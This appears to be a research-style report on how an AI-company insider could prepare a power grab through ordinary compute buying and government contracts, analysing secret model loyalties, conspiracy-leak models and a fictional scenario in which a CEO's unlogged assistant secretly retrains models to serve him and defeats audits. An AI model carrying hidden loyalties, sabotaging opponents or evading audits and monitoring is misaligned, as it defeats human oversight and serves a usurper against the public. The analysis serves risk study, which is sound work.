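# How ordinary AI business could serve as preparation for an insider power grab and shorten the secrecy it needs

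## What is an insider power grab, and which parts of it would need secrecy?

In an insider power grab, a person or small group inside an AI company takes control of a state, or gains comparable power, without legitimate authority. This differs from the more familiar risk that AI systems might escape human control, because the AI follows instructions and the danger comes from the people giving them. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) warns that the people who create or control advanced AI might use it to take over whole economies, militaries and governments.

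The usual objection to the idea of an insider power grab is that it would need too many people for too long, and one of them would talk. One reply is that most of the preparation would look like ordinary business, and often would be ordinary business, so a plotter would have little to hide until near the end. Whether the reply works depends on which parts of a power grab would need to be hidden, and identifying those parts requires a few definitions.

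### Power grabs, insiders and frontier companies

The term "coup" is too narrow for this report. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a dataset of coups worldwide since 1950, count only "illegal and overt" attempts to unseat the sitting executive, made by the military or other elites within the state apparatus. The article that introduced the dataset, Powell and Thyne (2011), excludes a 1959 episode in which military pressure forced out the Argentine cabinet, because President Frondizi stayed in office. An executive at an AI company holds no state office, might never act openly, and might choose to leave the president in place, so they could take control of a country without being counted in the dataset. This report therefore uses the looser term "power grab", and its definition includes the words "comparable power" to cover someone who rules behind the scenes.

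A power grab requires someone to take control that they have no right to, so the term doesn't cover every way that power could become concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes a broader danger, in which AI lets one actor or a few severely and irreversibly disempower most people. A company could in principle reach that point by selling good products. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode with Hadshar, reports Hadshar's view that extreme concentration could come about with no coup and no dramatic end to democracy. Growth of that sort may be alarming without being a power grab, though reasonable people will disagree about some borderline cases.

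An insider is someone whose position inside an AI company gives them access to its models, computing resources or decisions. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rated insiders as moderately likely to try to tamper secretly with advanced models, though less likely than hostile states, and singled out executives for scrutiny. A senior executive can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over whoever reviews it. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers, who work directly on training and draw less attention than a chief executive. But a junior employee who wants unusual access generally has to request it from someone who may ask for a reason.

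The companies in question are frontier companies, which train models about as capable as the best in existence. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

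Those operations run on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Few firms control the supply. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A frontier company outside those three mostly has to buy or rent compute from others, who can see it doing so. Buying compute is an example of groundwork, which means everything that makes a later power grab possible, whether or not anyone yet intends one.

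### How AI could stand in for accomplices

Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and enough of the workforce to turn up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this dependence on other people. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons development, and identifies three risk factors.

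An insider power grab could rely on an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. AI staff might follow orders that would lead some human employees to refuse, resign or call a journalist. This loyalty can arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the remaining engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would hurt productivity and gets its way. The company ends up with AI staff that will carry out unethical orders, though nobody has yet done anything an outsider would call sinister.

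Some experimental evidence suggests that models favour the boss's interests without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found that models reporting to a CEO were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment when the CEO's bonus depended on raising current earnings. The effect did not appear in a placebo version with an irrelevant metric. Disclosing the conflict of interest in general terms did not eliminate the effect, although some changes to the prompt helped. Skewing a budget recommendation is far less serious than helping to seize a government, and the finding shows only which way AI staff lean by default, not how far they would go.

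Forethought's next factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately trained into an AI model to advance a particular person's or group's interests. The model still serves its official users well enough to keep their trust. In April 2025, Forethought judged that putting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be difficult because it would take a lot of technical work. It expected this to get easier once AI does most AI research, since an executive could then give the work to AI systems, with few humans watching. Researchers have since built small-scale examples. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question the models had low detection rates, but those who monitored the training data detected the loyalty reliably.

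The last factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could get far ahead of the others. Access could also narrow inside a company. The more dangerous a model is, the stronger the case for keeping it from the public and even from most employees. But Forethought doubts that such limits would bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability.

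Outsiders might not know how large the gap had become. When Forethought published, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California has since required large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the statute defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by who gains power.

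The factors reinforce one another. Staff loyal to one leader could build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, and exclusive access would help hide the work. A secretly loyal model could then increase the leader's advantage further by giving its best effort only to the leader.

In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson contrasted the problems a head of state and a company executive would face in using AI to seize power. A president who wants obedient AI in the army can ask for it openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step. An AI company can get exclusive access more easily because it has its own models by default, but no government would knowingly deploy AI that answers to a supplier's chief executive. The AI's loyalty therefore has to be secret, and it has to stay secret even from detection methods that don't exist yet. Davidson pointed out that someone might invent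 a new test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. He thought that for much of the period of rapid AI progress, a company considering such a plan might well conclude that it would get caught.

So a hard part of the company route must be hidden, but that does not mean the rest must be.

### Would others see it, and would they understand it?

Whether a step needs secrecy depends on whether other people would see it and whether seeing it would reveal its purpose. Some steps would reveal their purpose only if somebody checked, so the steps fall into three classes.

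A dual-use step serves the business and would also serve a power grab. People can see the step, but even close scrutiny uncovers no plot, because the business reason is true. For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might learn the whole payment system because the firm needs someone to run it. That knowledge would be useful for embezzlement, but there is no plan to embezzle for anyone to discover, and there may never be one.

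A deniable step is an action that someone takes to further a power grab while giving a false but believable reason for it. Other people can see the action but not the motive. Suppose the bookkeeper asks a colleague for the second approval code, saying that the auditors want to run a test. The colleague hands it over and forgets about it. A call to the auditors would have exposed the lie, but people seldom check up on someone they have worked with for years.

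A covert step has no innocent explanation, so the plotters must hide it from everyone else. For example, suppose a bookkeeper pays an invoice from a supplier that does not exist. Anyone who knows about the payment and knows that the supplier is fake will recognize the fraud. The covert phase of a power grab is the period in which such acts or facts must stay hidden.

The classes matter because they differ in how many people could expose the plot. A witting participant knows the real purpose of the work they are helping with, and a discoverer is someone outside the plot who comes across evidence of it. Dual-use steps create neither, because thousands of people can build a data centre, finance it and report on it without holding any secret, even if it turns out years later that the person who ordered it was planning a power grab. Deniable steps need no witting participants, but they leave behind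 a false statement that a discoverer could find. Only covert steps force a plotter either to trust people or to do without them. The conspiracy-size argument holds that a plot needing many people for a long time will probably leak, and it applies fully only to covert steps.

Whether a step is dual-use or deniable depends on whether the reason given for it is true, which observers can't tell from the act itself. Two chief executives could sign the same contract, one to earn money and the other to prepare to take power. A step can also change class when it is seen alongside others. Ten requests for access may each look reasonable on their own but suspicious to someone who sees all ten.

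An act can also be both visible and unmistakable, and a classic military coup depends on such an act. In the AXRP interview, Davidson summarised the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of why plotters seize radio stations: each soldier wants to be on the winning side, so the plotters must make everyone believe that the matter is already settled. The plotters choose when to end their secrecy, and from then on they rely on publicity. A power grab by an AI insider might never include an unmistakable public act.

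### The CEO of OpenBrain

Alex Kastner imagined such a case in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a work of fiction published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The story illustrates how business and plotting could intertwine, but it is not evidence that they would, because Kastner decided what every guard, colleague and auditor in it would notice.

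Kastner states the conditions the story needs. Developers must be able to give AI systems the goals they intend, but checking a system's goals must remain hard enough that nobody catches the plot. One company and one country must have a commanding lead. The chief executive must be power-hungry and willing to act when the chance comes. Kastner also borrows the very fast AI progress of *AI 2027* to make the story concrete, though he expects the main dynamics to carry over to slower timelines.

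The two technical assumptions are in tension, as the AI Futures Project concedes. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive can't know whether it is loyal to him or using him, and that might deter a sane plotter. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Davidson on the same point, but Davidson was not persuaded that the fear would deter. He answered that a company could keep private tests that its model had never learned to pass, and that a large research effort should be able to train loyalty deliberately well before a model can develop and hide its own goals unaided. He did grant that companies seriously worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to push their systems into the military, which a plotter would need to do.

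Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI itself does not take over, the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in four would have to scale that range down to between 1.5% and 15% to get an overall chance. The guesses are higher if a small group counts as well as a lone CEO. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, gives an estimate of about 10% over 30 years for AI-enabled coups, but that estimate covers more kinds of plotter and has a time limit, so the two figures can't be used to check each other. All these figures are judgements by people who study the risk. They are very uncertain, since there are no past cases to calibrate them against and the guesses within one small team differ by a factor of ten.

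The story opens in July 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems already do most of its research. The CEO expects the government to step in soon and does not want to lose control. He thinks through company policy with a private AI assistant that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he begins to discuss with it whether the company's next models could be made loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill to do this himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers, but the assistant can do it if it gets enough access and some of the company's monitoring stops for a while.

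He already holds many administrative permissions, including some he has collected over the past month in case he decides to go ahead. He gets the rest from a few compliant employees in security and alignment by falsely telling them that he is running a confidential inquiry into insider threats. The story is plausible because the company has recently discovered Chinese spies. Copies of the assistant then alter the training of the next model so that it serves him while appearing to follow the company's published rules.

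The government steps in with an oversight committee that removes the CEO's special access, but by then the models are loyal to him, and each one passes that loyalty to its successor. In early 2028 the latest model and the committee, which is under its influence, lobby Washington to pool American compute in a single project, ostensibly to stay ahead of China. This in effect puts the rival companies under the control of OpenBrain's AI. By the end the CEO holds the real power, while the president keeps the title.

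Put to the two questions, the main steps come out like this:

| Step in the story | Would others see it? | Would seeing it reveal the purpose? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO has an unmonitored assistant | Probably, inside the company | No; he uses it for company business | Dual-use |
| He and the assistant discuss the plot | No | Yes | Covert |
| He gathers permissions over a month | In part, by whoever grants or reviews them | Only if someone asked what each was for | Deniable |
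| He asks for the remaining access, citing a spy inquiry | Yes, a few employees | Only if someone checked that the inquiry was real | Deniable |
| The assistant alters the models' training | No | Yes | Covert |
| OpenBrain's side lobbies to merge rival projects | Yes, the government and the rivals | Hardly; many people want this for honest reasons | Deniable |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The assistant has two rows because having the tool and plotting with it are different acts, and only the plotting would look bad. The permissions are mixed because those the CEO held before July came with the job, and only the later ones served the plan. An honest CEO could also have lobbied for the merger, so the lobbying could be classed as dual-use. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI, so the idea of a single national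 project has respectable supporters who aren't plotting anything.

The request for access is the best example of how a good cover works. The spies are real, a responsible company would investigate insider threats, and such an investigation justifies its own secrecy, so the employees have a decent reason not to compare notes. They help the plot without knowing it. Only one person in the story knows the truth, because Kastner has AI do the work for which an earlier plotter would have had to recruit engineers. If AI couldn't do that work unaided, the plot would need those engineers too, and the count would rise. The AI Futures Project also considers a version with a few senior allies or a team of devoted lieutenants. It suggests that more conspirators might leave fewer people likely to blow the whistle, though powerful AI may make human allies largely unnecessary.

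The cover also depends on lax security at the company. OpenBrain never made security a priority because it would have slowed the company down. The AI Futures Project observes that in a more mature organisation, even the CEO would get only the access his duties required, and several people would have to approve sensitive permissions. The spy story would then have to convince those people, whose job would be to question it.

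The altered training must also stay hidden for as long as anyone can test for the loyalty, because finding it would be incriminating. More covert acts follow, including flaws that the AI leaves in the code of autonomous weapons and quiet sabotage of the CEO's opponents. The visible steps also arouse suspicion. The heads of the rival companies distrust the merger and demand that their own AI systems audit OpenBrain's for hidden loyalties, and the government agrees. The audit finds nothing, because Kastner has made OpenBrain's model far more capable than the systems auditing it. If the lead had been narrower, the audit might have ended the plot.

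## Why do sceptics expect such a plot to leak?

Sceptics expect that a real plot would involve far more people than Kastner's fictional one, and would leak. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, traces the idea that conspiracies leak back to Machiavelli, and notes how often people dismiss a conspiracy theory by saying "someone would have talked". Hagen thinks there is little evidence for the idea. However, the careful version is much harder to refute than the casual one, so it should be set out properly before the objections.

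### The argument and the people who use it

Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calls the sceptics' case the argument from loose lips and finds three versions in the literature. In the first, the philosopher Brian Keeley argues that a large secret plot could come to light in so many ways that people who know this have no good reason to believe in one. Modern bureaucracies, he writes, contain "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled". The second, bolder version is that any big conspiracy would have come out by now. The third uses statistics to try to calculate how likely exposure is.

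All of these pass judgement on theories about the past. Someone who doubts that a future power grab could work needs a slightly different argument, because the exposure has to come early enough to matter. Put as strongly as possible, the conspiracy-size argument runs like this:

1. An insider who wanted to seize power would need many witting participants for a long time.
2. In any given year, each participant has some chance of exposing the plot, out of conscience, self-interest or carelessness.
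3. These chances accumulate, so with enough people and enough years exposure becomes likely, even if every participant is discreet.
4. Exposure would probably come while other people could still stop the plot.
5. The plot would therefore probably fail, and an insider who understood this would probably not start.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be especially talkative, and it allows that some plots succeed.

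Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as a case against worrying about AI companies, but parts of it come up in discussions of the risk. One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that anyone could shift the balance of power so far without the losers noticing that something was wrong. This objection depends on the victims noticing the plot rather than on accomplices revealing it. The commenter held it with low confidence, and later allowed that an AI vastly better than any human at politics would probably succeed.

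Davidson also takes exposure seriously. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he pointed out that employees might run their own tests on a secretly loyal model, that some would have tools for deeper analysis, and that training leaves records which the plotters might not manage to delete. But he thought only a small group would need to be in on the plot. Ideally for the plotters, it would include both the people who give the model its goals and the people who test for hidden ones, though those who set the goals might manage alone if they could read the testers' code. He and Filan both said they didn't know how the companies organise these teams, so the size of the group is a guess.

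There is some evidence that people at AI companies talk to journalists. Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees, according to Fortune (2025). People who were present repeated a remark the company's chief scientist made to his team in 2023 about building a bunker before releasing human-level AI. So a private remark to colleagues can end up in print within about two years. However, the remark was odd, not criminal, and someone who had helped to plan a power grab would have far more to lose by talking.

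Others expect that AI companies could keep very large secrets. The blog post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could hide even a period in which its AI systems rapidly overtook human intelligence, without the state placing the project under national-security rules. Forethought instead challenges the first premise, arguing that AI could stand in for accomplices, which would leave few people able to leak the plot.

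### A formula for keeping secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model to estimate how many people are too many for a plot to stay secret. He applied it to popular beliefs about science, such as that NASA faked the moon landings or that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. The model covers only exposure from inside, whether deliberate or accidental, and assumes that a single leak ends the plot.

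It uses four quantities. N is the number of participants, t is the number of years the plot has lasted, and p is the chance that any one participant exposes it in a given year. L is the chance of at least one fatal leak within those t years.

If each person has a chance p of exposing the plot this year, each has a chance 1 − p of not doing so. If their behaviour is independent, the chance that all N keep the secret for the year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that somebody doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats that last figure as the average number of leaks per year, so the average over t years is t times as large. He then applies the Poisson distribution, a standard tool for rare and independent events, in which the chance of no event at all is exp(−average). The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

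L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With 1,000 people and Grimes's lowest value of p, 4.09 in a million, the chance of a leak is about 0.4% in any one year and about 4% over ten years.

For plots of this size, the risk of a leak depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A hundred people keeping a secret for a century run the same 4% risk as a thousand people keeping one for a decade. Halving the length of a plot therefore reduces the risk as much as halving the number of members.

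The formula works only if the number of participants stays the same. Grimes also wanted to cover plots whose members die or leave, and he did so by putting a changing N into the same equation. Three days after publication a reader pointed out the mistake on the journal's website. As nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, explained, the resulting curves rose and then fell, as if a plot that had already come out could become secret again. The reader compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk moment by moment:

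L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

N(s) is the number of participants at time s, and the integral sums the yearly risk from the start of the plot to year t. If N is constant, this reduces to the original formula, so Grimes's main results still hold.

A second oddity is that Grimes uses a yearly probability in place of an average number of leaks, so the average can never exceed one leak a year, however many people take part. In 2016 he calculated that a cover-up by 714,000 drug-company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure after 3.17 years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) counted in weeks instead, and a cover-up by 886,640 such employees reached the same point in 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, which raised the ceiling to one leak a week. For a plot with a few thousand members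 or fewer, the unit makes almost no difference.

### Three scandals and one very small number

Everything then depends on p. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that eventually came out.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
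| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 how the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet users' data under a programme called PRISM. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them after it was known to cure the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked at the FBI laboratory, spent years writing to his superiors about unsound forensic methods before the scandal became public. A later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 analysts who specialised in hair comparison had given misleading testimony.

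To get p from each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. He then solved the formula for the smallest p that would make this true:

p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

He chose large values of N on purpose, because a larger N gives a smaller p, and he wanted a p so low that nobody could accuse him of rigging the result against the conspirators. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, though he accepted that far fewer would have known about the programme. The 6,700 is a modern count of Public Health Service officers, which he used because he could not readily find historical figures. He based his predictions on the lowest of the three values of p.

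With that value, about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the same risk, about 1,250 people can keep one for ten years, and about 250 for fifty years. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable. This somewhat overstates his result, since his own formula gives a thousand people a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years.

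With the FBI value, the five-year limit falls from about 2,500 people to 42. Grimes gave a reason for preferring the low value of p, but the sixtyfold gap between his cases suggests that no single p describes conspiracies in general. Another commenter on the journal's site made this complaint at the time. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had been open about their limits. That is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but not much of a reason to rely on the 2,500 figure.

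### Do conspiracies tend to fail?

Philosophers who study conspiracy theories have mostly criticised the model. Their oldest objection, which Hagen credits to David Coady, is that we only know about the plots that were exposed. We can't count the ones that stayed secret, so we can't say what share of all plots fail. This objection applies to any argument of this type. Ross adds that the plots that stayed secret may differ from the exposed ones in just the ways that matter. The plotters who kept their secret may punish talkers more harshly or choose more carefully whom to tell.

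Grimes conceded that relying on exposed cases might give too high a value of p, but thought that his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He also pointed out that even small plots such as Watergate had been exposed quickly. But Watergate is itself an exposed case, so citing it repeats the bias. A sample of failed plots makes secrets look harder to keep than they are, and nobody knows by how much. Ross doubts that research could settle the question, because a proper experiment would need dishonest participants who felt little guilt, and would have to threaten them with ruin if they talked, which no ethics board would approve.

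Hagen also disputes the length Grimes gave the Tuskegee study. It began in 1932, but Grimes counted from 1947 because he considered the study unethical only once penicillin was available. Hagen replies that the doctors deceived their patients from the beginning, so the relevant figure is the full 40 years the secret lasted. He is right about this, but the correction changes less than he suggests. Using 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 in a million and raises the five-year limit from about 2,500 people to nearly 4,000. Hagen is wrong to argue that one secret of this size lasting four decades invalidates the whole analysis, because even with Grimes's original p, a plot of 6,700 people has about one chance in three of lasting that long.

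The headcounts are a more serious weakness. For the supposed moon-landing hoax, Grimes assumed 411,000 conspirators, everyone NASA employed at its peak in 1965. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that Grimes confuses the size of a conspiracy with its structure. A plot can look enormous even though only a few people know its purpose, because the rest may be helping without realising it. Hagen guesses that a few hundred people might have been in a position to give away a faked landing, about a thousandth of Grimes's figure.

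Grimes had conceded the principle in the 2016 paper, where he wrote that if some participants didn't know about the plot, only those with "adequate knowledge of the deception" should count towards N. He argued that this would not rescue the theories he was attacking, because other scientists check scientific claims and would either discover a fraud or have to join it. He repeated the point in 2021, writing that the appeal to compartments "fails utterly" for a medical or scientific conspiracy. This is persuasive for climate science, where thousands of researchers work with the data, but much less so for a secret inside one company. Outsiders may be able to test the company's models, but nobody routinely checks a chief executive's private instructions the way scientists check each other's claims.

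The critics don't spell out that correcting only one of Grimes's headcount errors can mislead. He counted too many people in the three known scandals, which made p, and therefore L, too low. He also counted too many in suspected plots, which made L too high, so the two errors partly cancel. Anyone who corrects only the second, by applying a p averaged over the whole NSA to a handful of people who all know everything, will make the plot look less likely to leak than it is. In the FBI case, for example, counting only the 28 hair analysts raises p to more than 4 in 1,000, and three people would already run more than a 5% risk of a leak over five years. That result is no more trustworthy than the figure of 2,500, because some of the analysts may not have known that their methods were unsound and because, according to Dentith, the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them.

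The formula also assumes that members of a plot behave independently, which Ross disputes. Somebody who has kept a secret for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh, and leaders can frighten the others into silence. Both effects make long secrecy more likely than the formula implies. But members can also make one another more likely to talk. Grimes himself noted that a plot which began to get rid of its members would spread panic among the rest. Because the formula leaves out these effects, it could overestimate or underestimate the chance of a leak from a particular group.

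Hagen uses Grimes's own cases to show that a single leak is often not enough to expose a plot, as Grimes assumed it would be. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's leak, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone acted, and a group of Black professionals who sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers got no response. Hagen's other examples, which include supposed confessions about the Kennedy assassination, are weaker evidence because those confessions may have been false.

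In the conspiracy-size argument, p should be the chance of a leak that people believe and act on, which is lower than the chance that someone talks. Whether a leak is believed and acted on depends on whether the person has proof, how easily others can discredit them, and whether the accused can offer a harmless explanation. Ross gives the example of a conspirator who drunkenly confesses to a stranger in a bar, which reveals the secret without endangering the plot.

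Even a leak that everyone believes may come too late. Coady's second point, as Hagen reports it, is that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so a plot that eventually came out didn't necessarily fail. This hardly matters in the debate about old conspiracy theories, since anyone who doubts a theory about 1963 only needs the truth to have emerged at some time in the decades since. But it is central to a power grab, because a plotter needs the secret to last only until nobody can reverse the result, and may not care what historians find out later. The relevant t is therefore the time until the plotter is secure, which could be much shorter than the time until the truth comes out.

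The argument is weakest against small groups. Ross calculates that, with Grimes's preferred value of p, a plot of 100 people has a 4% chance of being exposed within a century, and that the chance would take more than 7,000 years to reach 95%. With the FBI value, the risk over a century would be about 91%, so the lower estimate shouldn't reassure a plotter much. But whichever value is correct, Ross is still right that the argument cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

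Grimes would largely agree. He thought that plots that stay secret probably do so because they have few members, not because those members are unusually discreet. Hagen accepts that, all else equal, a larger plot is more likely to be exposed than a smaller one. They disagree mainly about how many people would have to know about a given plot. For an insider power grab, that number depends on how much of the work requires people who know its purpose.

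## How could buying compute and winning government contracts also prepare a power grab?

Almost nobody needs to know about a plot for a company to buy compute and win government contracts, and both would put a plotter in a much better position to seize power. But many people watch these purchases and contracts.

### Why a plotter and an honest executive would both want compute

Compute would determine how many AI workers a plotter could run. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, each working around the clock, if the AI used computing power about as efficiently as a human brain. Compute also speeds up research, so a company with more of it than its rivals could pull ahead, then extend its lead by buying more chips.

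An honest chief executive wants compute because the company can't make or sell its product without it. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published a prospectus for its public share offering in October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company told investors its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue. Revenue of about two dollars for every dollar spent on compute is enough to explain why a company would want more. Nothing suggests that Anthropic, or any other company named here, wants compute for anything except business and research.

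AI companies' spending commitments are large enough to cover almost any ambition. The October prospectus put Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at between $542 billion and $567 billion. An amendment two weeks later listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of that is for computing, though the two totals may not include exactly the same things. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 range from $600 billion to $700 billion.

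A chief executive who wanted compute for a power grab could ask for it openly, giving the board, lenders and press the same reasons as everyone else in the industry. The executive's account of what the chips could earn would be true.

### Who sees the chips, and who sees what they run

Nobody could hide the build-out of large AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 of them using satellite images and building permits. Together they would draw 20.4 gigawatts at full capacity, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power equals that of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 AI chips.

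Many outsiders also have money at stake. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies put up the buildings and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, and some of the power agreements run for 20 years. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic, although nobody had publicly confirmed the deal when Augment wrote.

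All these people have good reason to check whether the company can pay its bills, but much less reason to ask what a particular group of chips is running on a given night, and most of them couldn't find out. Owning chips, having the right to use them and deciding what they run are separate powers, often held by different people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

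| Developer | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
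| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind spans a range of about 1.5 million chips because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its compute between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Epoch's staff specialise in counting data centres, but they are estimating from the outside and could not spot a small private project.

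A private project could need only a small share of these companies' compute. Epoch AI notes that a million H100 equivalents could handle dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One such run would therefore have taken only 1% or 2% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Training a current frontier model takes far more, but altering an existing model usually takes much less than training one from scratch.

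Cloud companies see more than Epoch AI does. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. But a cloud company can know that a customer's chips are busy without knowing what they are doing. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to chips across several suppliers, to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. As a side effect, each supplier probably sees only its own part of the work, and only people inside Anthropic can see all of it.

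Forethought points out that senior figures have a lot of influence over how their company allocates compute, and might direct more of it to their own projects. A chief executive who did this would have to give whoever runs the scheduling system a convincing reason, such as a confidential product, and might also have to convince research teams that are waiting for chips. It is unclear how many people can see the whole list of jobs, and the number probably varies from company to company. Buying the compute is a dual-use step, since the business needs it. Giving a false explanation for using some of it would be a deniable step, and a few colleagues would be in a position to doubt that explanation.

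### What compute would not give

Buying compute would not give a plotter control of an army or a government, and the plotter could still lose the compute. A company that rents chips can lose access to them if the owner stops supplying them, and Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first. Data centres are also in known places and need a lot of electricity, so a government could have their power cut off if it realised in time what was happening and officials still followed its orders.

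Compute bills limit how much capacity an executive could divert. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave whenever they like. Most of the capacity therefore has to earn money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the rest for research and training. A plotter would find it easier to take compute from the research half, because customers wouldn't notice a slowdown there, though the researchers might.

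No company has most of the world's compute, either. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of it. A plotter at one of them would face four rivals of broadly similar size, plus others who control a large amount of compute.

Company law gives some people the formal right to object. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, but that a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders could therefore outvote other shareholders and still face a board whose majority they did not choose. How much the board would restrain a chief executive depends on what directors are told, and boards rarely review individual computing jobs.

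### What government contracts would add

A usurper with a data centre full of loyal AI would still have to get control of the institutions that hold power. Government contracts would help by putting the company's models inside those institutions, where officials might come to depend on them. A contract also gives executives a reason to talk regularly to ministers and generals.

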